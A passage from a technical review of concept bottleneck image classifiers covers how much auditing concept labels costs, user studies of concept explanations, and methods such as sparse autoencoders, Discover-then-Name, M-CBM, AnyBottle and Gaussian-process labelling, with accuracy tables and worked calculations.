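That takes 1,160 judgements for 40 concepts and 130,500 for 4,500. At five seconds each, the short vocabulary takes about an hour and a half and the long one 181 hours. The 95% applies to each concept separately, however. If 1,000 of the concepts had an error rate of exactly 10%, about 47 of them would pass. Keeping the chance that any such concept passes below 5% requires more images per concept, and the number grows with the vocabulary:

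| Goal | 40 concepts | 4,500 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| exclude 10% errors, each concept separately | 1,160 | 130,500 |
| exclude 10% errors, all concepts at once | 2,560 | 490,500 |
| exclude 1% errors, each concept separately | 11,960 | 1,345,500 |

The choice of images matters as much as their number. If a concept appears in 1% of images, there is about a 75% chance that none of 29 random images shows it. An auditor can instead sample images that the model marks "present" to test for false alarms. Testing for missed concepts requires images that show the concept, and finding 29 of those would require checking about 2,900 random ones.

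In *RadPRISM* (2026), readers did an audit of this kind. They judged a model's concept labels on chest x-rays, with about 95 to 100 cases per concept in each of two datasets. In one dataset, 2 of the 99 labels for "pacemaker" were wrong, which rules out an error rate above about 6% if the cases are independent. For "feeding tube", 21 of 100 were wrong, a difference that an average over all concepts would have hidden.

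### What sampling, pooling and software can save

An auditor can save time by rejecting a concept at its first error. A concept whose score is wrong on 30% of images then takes an average of 3.3 judgements to reject. If half of the 4,500 concepts were that bad and the rest were perfect, the audit would take about 73,000 judgements instead of 130,500. But this rule also rejects many decent concepts. A score that is wrong on 5% of images has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 images without an error.

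Pooling judgements across the whole vocabulary saves far more time. A random sample of 1,000 judgements takes less than an hour and a half and measures an average error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. But it doesn't show which concepts are wrong, and at least 3,500 of the 4,500 concepts wouldn't get a single judgement.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of checking the names of units. They wanted to measure the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across all test images. Asking three online workers about every image would cost around $600 per name. Instead, they mostly chose images on which both the unit's activation and the vision-language model SigLIP's estimate for the concept stood out. They corrected for this by weighting each image in inverse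 proportion to its chance of selection. This method, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

The workers' mistakes were a second problem. They were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, a perfect concept score would have only a 1.8% chance of getting through 29 images without an apparent error, so the simple audit above requires very reliable judges. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the workers' answers with a prior probability from SigLIP. If the prior is 1% and two workers say "yes", the probability that the concept is present is

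(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

With a prior of 50%, it would be 0.98. Using SigLIP this way cut the number of ratings by roughly another factor of five. With 90 images and two workers per image, each name cost $0.72, so 4,500 names would cost $3,240.

This makes a large audit affordable, but the estimated correlation is still off by 12% to 16% on average, and it isn't an error rate that a user could apply to a single image. The result also depends partly on SigLIP. If a bottleneck learned its concepts from a similar model, the two may make the same mistakes, and the prior would then favour the wrong answer. Online workers also can't replace radiologists for medical concepts.

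Software can also check every concept first and leave people only the doubtful cases. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests having people check whether a name fits the images that activate a unit, and using generated pictures to test whether other images of the concept activate it too. Errors that the software misses never reach a person, so the auditor still has to check a sample of the concepts it passed.

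### Two experiments with real decisions

Checking concepts is worth the effort only if it helps people make better decisions. Most of the evidence on corrections comes from simulations that insert the correct concept values, but in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people's decisions in two online experiments with 705 participants. In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a CUB photograph showed.

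Both bottlenecks used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and got no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, except for the last 151 recruits for the bird experiment, whom they assigned so as to balance the groups. The first group had no help, the second saw only the model's answer, and the third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The fourth saw all of this and could also switch concepts on or off to see whether the model's answer changed.

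| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| answer only | 81% | 79% |
| answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. With the birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. Their advantage over the group that saw only the answer was not significant.

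### The case for usefulness

Explanations should help most when the model is wrong, and some evidence suggests that they do. On the emails the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

People also mostly changed the concepts that needed changing. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others.

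In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from one of two models. Seeing concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other. Blackjack is a favourable case because the concepts largely determine the best move and anyone can check them.

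In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with using an AI system that gave none, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Eye tracking showed that they looked longer and with more effort when they disagreed with the system, so explanations may take the most effort in the cases where they matter most.

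### The case against

The bird experiment shows a significant advantage over the model's answer alone only after Bogani and colleagues exclude the 30 of 86 people who never changed a concept. The remaining 56 were 86% accurate, and the advantage was barely significant (p = 0.049). These people may have been more motivated, and the researchers couldn't remove less motivated people from the other groups in the same way. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. But changing concepts didn't improve accuracy on the emails at all, so that result is weak evidence about the role of motivation in the bird experiment.

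The group that could change concepts also scored only three points higher than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time.

The conditions were unusually good, because Bogani and colleagues checked the labels by hand and chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible. Two of them labelled the concepts independently and initially agreed on 90% of judgements for the birds but only 74% for the emails. The researchers suggest that concepts help most when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to judge. The two experiments fit this explanation but differ in many other ways, so they can't confirm it.

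Wrong concepts may make people less likely to accept a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model classified correctly, people who could see the concepts but not change them had estimated odds of accepting its answer that fell by 28% for each wrong concept, but the uncertainty is large enough to include no effect. People who could change the concepts showed no such decline.

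Furby and colleagues also studied 12 doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology, who used a bottleneck model with 22 skin concepts. The model was right on seven of the ten images, and the participants were right 78% of the time. Since they agreed with the model's first answer on 77.5% of the images, they must have made the same mistake as the model on about half of those it got wrong. It is unclear whether this was misplaced trust, because the study had no group without the model and the same images may be hard for everyone. Only seven of the 12 participants changed any concepts. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Being able to change concepts didn't significantly improve accuracy in the Blackjack experiment either.

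Other medical evaluations are even smaller. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist rated a model's concepts and reasoning on 20 breast-imaging cases. Even if the radiologist had found no errors, 20 cases would only rule out error rates above 14%. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 11 concepts, few enough for a radiologist to read in full, but it does not test whether radiologists find the explanations useful, leaving that to future work.

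## Can a smaller or discovered vocabulary do the same work?

A developer who starts from a list of names can't be sure that the backbone can detect what they describe. When it can't, the score for a name must follow something else. Some researchers therefore start with features that the backbone already computes and then look for a name for each one, although some features may have no fitting name. The developer can also discard features that the task doesn't need, which shortens the audit.

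### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool for the first step is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Each item is a direction in activation space. The encoder turns the activation a into a list of strengths h, one per item, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

h = ReLU(W_E (a − b_D) + b_E)
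â = W_D h + b_D

W_E and W_D are matrices, b_D and b_E are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_D are the directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many images, of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ h

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total strength and pushes most strengths to zero.

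Suppose the constants are zero and the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The cardinal photograph has the activation (5, 3), and the encoder's weighted sums for it are 1, −0.75 and 5. ReLU turns these into the strengths 1, 0 and 5, and the decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 3). The strengths 5, 3 and 0 would rebuild the activation equally well, but their total is 8 instead of 6, so training favours the first set of strengths.

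Real lists are much longer. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 items on the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. About 39 items are active on a typical image, and the network keeps about 97% of its accuracy when it receives the rebuilt activations.

This training doesn't use words. It keeps an item if the item helps to rebuild activations with little total strength, whether or not a person would recognise it. As with other sparse decompositions, a strength of zero doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

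### Discover-then-Name: the closest word in CLIP's space

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors for CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures. Their main version has 8,192 items. The method compares an item's direction p directly with CLIP's text vector T(v) for a word v. From the 20,000 most common English words, it picks the one with the largest

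cos(p, T(v))

Some word is always closest, even when none fits.

A linear classifier then predicts the class from the strengths. On ImageNet, it was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors. The autoencoder learned to preserve those vectors, so a small loss of accuracy is expected and is not evidence that the names are correct.

An internal survey with 22 responses tested the names of 15 items. Five came from the 2,000 items closest to their word, five from the 2,000 furthest from theirs, and five from the rest. For each item, people saw the pictures that activated it most, four from each of three datasets. They rated whether the pictures had something in common and whether the name described it. On both questions, they generally rated the items higher than CLIP's original units with names from CLIP-Dissect. The pictures had less in common when the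 item was further from its word, and some items in the furthest group had no recognisable theme. The 2,000 furthest items make up almost a quarter of the vocabulary, but a sample of five is too small to estimate how many of them are unusable.

A comparison with human labels was less favourable. On SUNAttributes, a dataset of scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes, the overlap between the attributes that the items detected and those that people had marked was 18.3%, measured as intersection over union. At that level, if the model and the people each marked ten attributes, they would agree on about three. Scoring the attributes directly with CLIP did slightly better, at 22.0%.

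The names also depend on the word list. Two items were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added these two phrases to the list, each item got the right one. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. The items hadn't changed, so someone who read "lisbon" as a reason for a decision would wrongly conclude that the model had recognised a city.

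The best evidence that the names are useful comes from a test on photographs of land birds and water birds. In training, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, while the test set mixed them. Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five items per class and sorted the ten names by hand into birds (such as "sparrow" and "gull") and everything else (such as "forest" and "beach"). Deleting the second group raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for land birds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%, which is roughly the effect that the names suggest. But the classifier still got only 71.3% of water birds on land right, perhaps because items such as "gull" also respond to water. The paper shows a similar problem with "plane", which was active on a picture of an airport terminal.

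These deletions changed the model for all images, which is a different test from correcting one score on one photograph. Reading a decision can be quick because a few items often account for most of it, but auditing all 8,192 names would take about 330 hours at 29 images per name and five seconds per image. The vocabulary also lacks detail for specialised tasks. CC3M didn't yield fine-grained concepts such as the body parts of birds.

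### M-CBM: new scores for the discovered names

De Santis and colleagues treat a name as a hypothesis about what an item detects. Their method, M-CBM, uses the autoencoder to find candidates and then trains a new score for each name:

1. An autoencoder learns items from a network already trained for the task. The method drops items that are never or very rarely active.
2. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, sees ten images that activate an item, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, half of which look similar to the first ten. It proposes a name, which may not be a class name.
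3. The method merges names that mean almost the same.
4. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent on up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the item.
5. A linear layer learns these labels from the backbone's activations, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from its scores.

This produced 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC2018 (seven kinds of skin lesion) and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost $0.16 per concept, or about $420 for the ImageNet vocabulary.

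GPT-4.1 judges images in grids of 25, next to a second grid of examples, because judging them one at a time would raise the labelling cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. On CUB, its answers agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time. Agreement was 65.9% without the examples and 74.0% with one image at a time. The human labels are noisy, so the true accuracy may be higher.

GPT-4.1 could also learn the wrong concept from the examples. If most pictures that activate an item show both a crest and snow, it might start to mark snow. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing five of the 25 examples with images of an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked 23.2% of the images with that unrelated concept, compared with 19.8% of other images without the target concept. The difference isn't statistically significant, and they conclude that the labels are robust. But the test included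 only 293 images with the unrelated concept, so the true difference could be as large as eight percentage points.

### Counting contributions instead of weights

The number of effective concepts (NEC) counts the non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that capping the NEC also limits the vocabulary. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. A class such as "pineapple" may need one set of concepts for peeled fruit and another for fruit in a field, even though a single photograph needs only one set.

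Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). The contribution of concept k to a class on one image is

u_k = |score of concept k × weight of concept k for the class|

The NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total, with this number averaged over all images and classes and τ set to 0.95. For example, if five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 to "cardinal", the total is 10 and the largest contributions have to reach 9.5. The first three add up to 9 and the first four to 9.6, so the count is 4. With τ = 1, the count would be 5, the number of non-zero weights, and NCC would be the same as NEC.

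The NCC more closely matches what a reader sees, but the 5% it leaves out can decide a close case. If all five contributions are positive and "scarlet tanager" has a logit of 9.8, "cardinal" wins only because of the fifth concept, which the NCC doesn't count. The average can also hide images that need many more concepts.

In practice, NCC is slightly more lenient than NEC. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM uses 47 concepts on the skin images and is 72.8% accurate, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% accuracy at an NEC of 5.

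The table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5. The version of VLG-CBM shown is modified so that its detector searches every image for every concept, which required too much computation for ImageNet. Discover-then-Name uses CLIP ViT-B/16 as its backbone, while the others use the original network in the last row.

| Method | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
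| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

When De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model was still almost as accurate as the network without a bottleneck, with only one or two concepts per prediction. This confirms the shortcut that its labelling scheme suggested, in which a phrase listed for one species can become a detector of that species, whatever the phrase means. The shortcut was a good reason to modify VLG-CBM, and in their modified version accuracy fell with both real and random phrases.

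M-CBM also did worse with random phrases than with real ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. The real phrases therefore had an advantage only in very short explanations, and even there the random phrases did much better than guessing.

Another experiment shows how weakly accuracy on CUB depends on the quality of the concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, which gave vaguer names and left fewer of them after merging:

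| | CUB, GPT-4.1 | CUB, InternVL3.5 | ImageNet, GPT-4.1 | ImageNet, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 278 | 195 | 2,648 | 1,768 |
| AUC of concept scores | 90.0% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| Class accuracy at an NCC of 5 | 73.7% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 56.8% |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 15 points along with the concept scores. On CUB, it fell by only two points. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain the smaller drop.

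The AUCs measure agreement with labels from the same language model that labelled the training images, so they can't show whether a score is right. The paper gives one example of a correction. The model misclassified a skin lesion as a carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that score to zero gave the right class. M-CBM's explanations are short enough to read, but someone would still have to audit all 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

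### AnyBottle: adding one feature at a time

*AnyBottle* goes further in shortening the list. It starts with an autoencoder of 8,192 items for image patches and selects the few that reproduce the behaviour of a teacher, a small neural network trained on the same backbone without any bottleneck. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the selected items with a least-squares fit. The part that the fit can't explain is the residual R.
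2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals and find the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. Shortlist up to 30 items that are active on those patches.
4. Add the item with the highest residual score and retrain the classifier.

If c is an item's list of strengths across all images, its residual score is

‖c · R‖ / ‖c‖

Suppose the residual for one class and four photographs is (2, 2, −2, −2). An item with strengths (1, 1, 0, 0) has c · R = 4 and ‖c‖ = 1.41, so its score is 2.83. An item with strengths (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0. Dividing by ‖c‖ prevents an item from scoring higher just because its strengths are large, so an item with strengths (10, 10, 0, 0) also scores 2.83.

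An item for snow gets the same score as an item for crests if both are active on the same photographs. According to the paper, if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will rely on it too, although a person should notice this more easily in a short list.

After the selection, the final classifier trains with nested dropout. Each training step picks a random number l and sets every item after the first l selected items to zero, so the classifier learns to work with any number of items from the start of the list. In use, it can add items one by one until its confidence is high enough. Its confidence passed 90% with two items for a photograph of a gorilla, but for a polar bear it took five items to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

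The table shows how many items the method selected on six datasets and how far its accuracy was from the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a version that adds items at random. Imagenette, Dogs, Mixed and Machines are small subsets of ImageNet.

| Dataset (classes) | Items | Gap to teacher | Items, random | Gap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
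| Dogs (10) | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Mixed (20) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Machines (15) | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Flowers (102) | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions (7) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, random items gave almost the same accuracy, but 1.4 to 5.4 times as many items were needed, so careful selection mainly shortens the list. It also makes the items more coherent. On Imagenette, a score for how similar an item's strongest image regions are was 0.44 for the selected items and 0.27 for random ones.

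The paper also compares AnyBottle with the label-free bottleneck, Discover-then-Name and two other methods. Because the backbones differ, it measures each method against a teacher on the same backbone. AnyBottle used fewer concepts on all but one dataset. The gap to its teacher was at least as good as every other method's, except on the skin lesions, where Discover-then-Name came closer to its own teacher with about ten times as many concepts.

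The audit becomes much more manageable. At 29 images per item and five seconds per image, it would take under an hour and a half for Imagenette and 18 hours for the skin lesions.

A short list also makes it practical to name each item more thoroughly. A software agent based on a multimodal language model proposes a name, generates or edits pictures to test it, and checks how the item responds, for up to 25 rounds. The agent still makes mistakes, such as calling one Imagenette item a fuel nozzle when several of the images that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The paper recommends that a person check every name before anyone relies on the bottleneck for important decisions, but it reports no such check of its own names and no test of corrections.

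### Features that no short name fits

The shortest possible bottleneck has one item per class, and each item detects its class, so the bottleneck would be accurate but explain nothing. A shorter list is therefore an improvement only if its items still stand for properties that a person can judge separately.

*AnyBottle* comes close to this extreme on some datasets. On four of the six, including Flowers, the selection starts with one class-specific item per class. Up to 102 of the 166 Flowers items may have entered the list this way. One Flowers item has a name describing a round, trumpet-shaped flower. The name fits the pictures that activate the item most, but those pictures don't show whether it responds to the shape or to a particular species.

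The vocabulary is also small partly because the method uses the exact strength of each item. When it used only yes-or-no items, it needed 90 items instead of 34 for Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 for Flowers. The strengths evidently carry information that the extra items have to replace. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as how clearly a part is visible, but the item's name doesn't describe it.

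Other items have names that combine several properties. In M-CBM's explanation of one melanoma, the largest contribution came from "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". A dermatologist who sees asymmetric borders but uniform colour can't give a yes-or-no answer about whether this concept is present. Splitting the name into separate concepts would make each one easier to judge but lengthen the list.

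Skin lesions needed the most items in AnyBottle, and the names of those items are among the least convincing. Of five items the researchers drew at random, one refers to thin dark hairs on pale skin and another to normal pale skin. Neither is a sign of disease, and the pictures for both vary considerably. Having names lets a dermatologist object to these items, which is an advantage, but the dermatologist would first have to find out whether the names are right.

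A hierarchy is another way to reduce what a person has to read. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) organises CLIP concepts into one. A tree with three levels and ten branches at each step contains 1,110 concepts, but a reader who follows one path sees only three. An auditor still has to check all 1,110, and an early mistake sends the reader down the wrong branch. If each step is right 95% of the time, the whole path is right about 86% of the time.

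None of these designs checks whether a score is based on the right evidence in a given image. *AnyBottle* suggests adding such a check and points to *Towards Fine-grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which has one for medical images.

### What 340 labelled images buy

For a vocabulary that is already short, a developer can go back to human labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, label a few hundred images and spread these labels to the rest. Their method places all images in the space of CLIP or DINOv3 and predicts each concept with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives nearby labelled images more influence. The similarity of two images at a distance r is proportional to

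exp(−r² / 2ρ²)

where the method learns ρ from the data. With ρ = 1, a labelled image at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 3 has 0.01. If no labelled image is close, the model reports high uncertainty, and the method uses this to decide which concepts people should label next.

The table shows how well the concept scores match the human labels after 340 images. The measure is the F1 score, averaged over "present" and "absent" and then over the concepts. The third column gives the best score among LaBo, label-free and VLG-CBM, three bottlenecks that learn their concepts from models.

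| Dataset | Share of images with labels | Labels from models only | Standard bottleneck, 340 images | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 images | Gaussian process on DINOv3, 340 images | Standard bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
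| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Marking every concept absent would score about 0.45 on these datasets. The bottlenecks without human labels are barely better than that on Shapes3D and CelebA, and no better on the skin lesions. A few hundred labelled images make a large difference, but adding more helps less. On CUB, a linear probe on CLIP with labels for all 4,800 training images scored only about three points higher than the Gaussian process with 340.

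Of the methods here, this one has the strongest evidence that its scores agree with human judgement, but two of the datasets are weak tests. The seven "concepts" for the skin lesions are diagnoses, and the task is to tell benign from malignant, so a high score for "melanoma" doesn't explain why the model suspects melanoma. On CUB, the model can match the concept labels better by recognising the species, as other bottlenecks can. Debole and colleagues measure how far the scores mix up different concepts, but they don't test whether the scores respond to the right part of the image or how people's corrections affect the answer.

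The labelling effort also grows with the vocabulary. With CUB's 112 concepts, labelling 340 images takes up to 38,080 judgements, or about 53 hours at five seconds each. With 4,500 concepts, labelling the same number of images would take more than 2,000 hours. The results may not hold for rare concepts, since a typical concept in these four datasets is present in 12% to 22% of cases.
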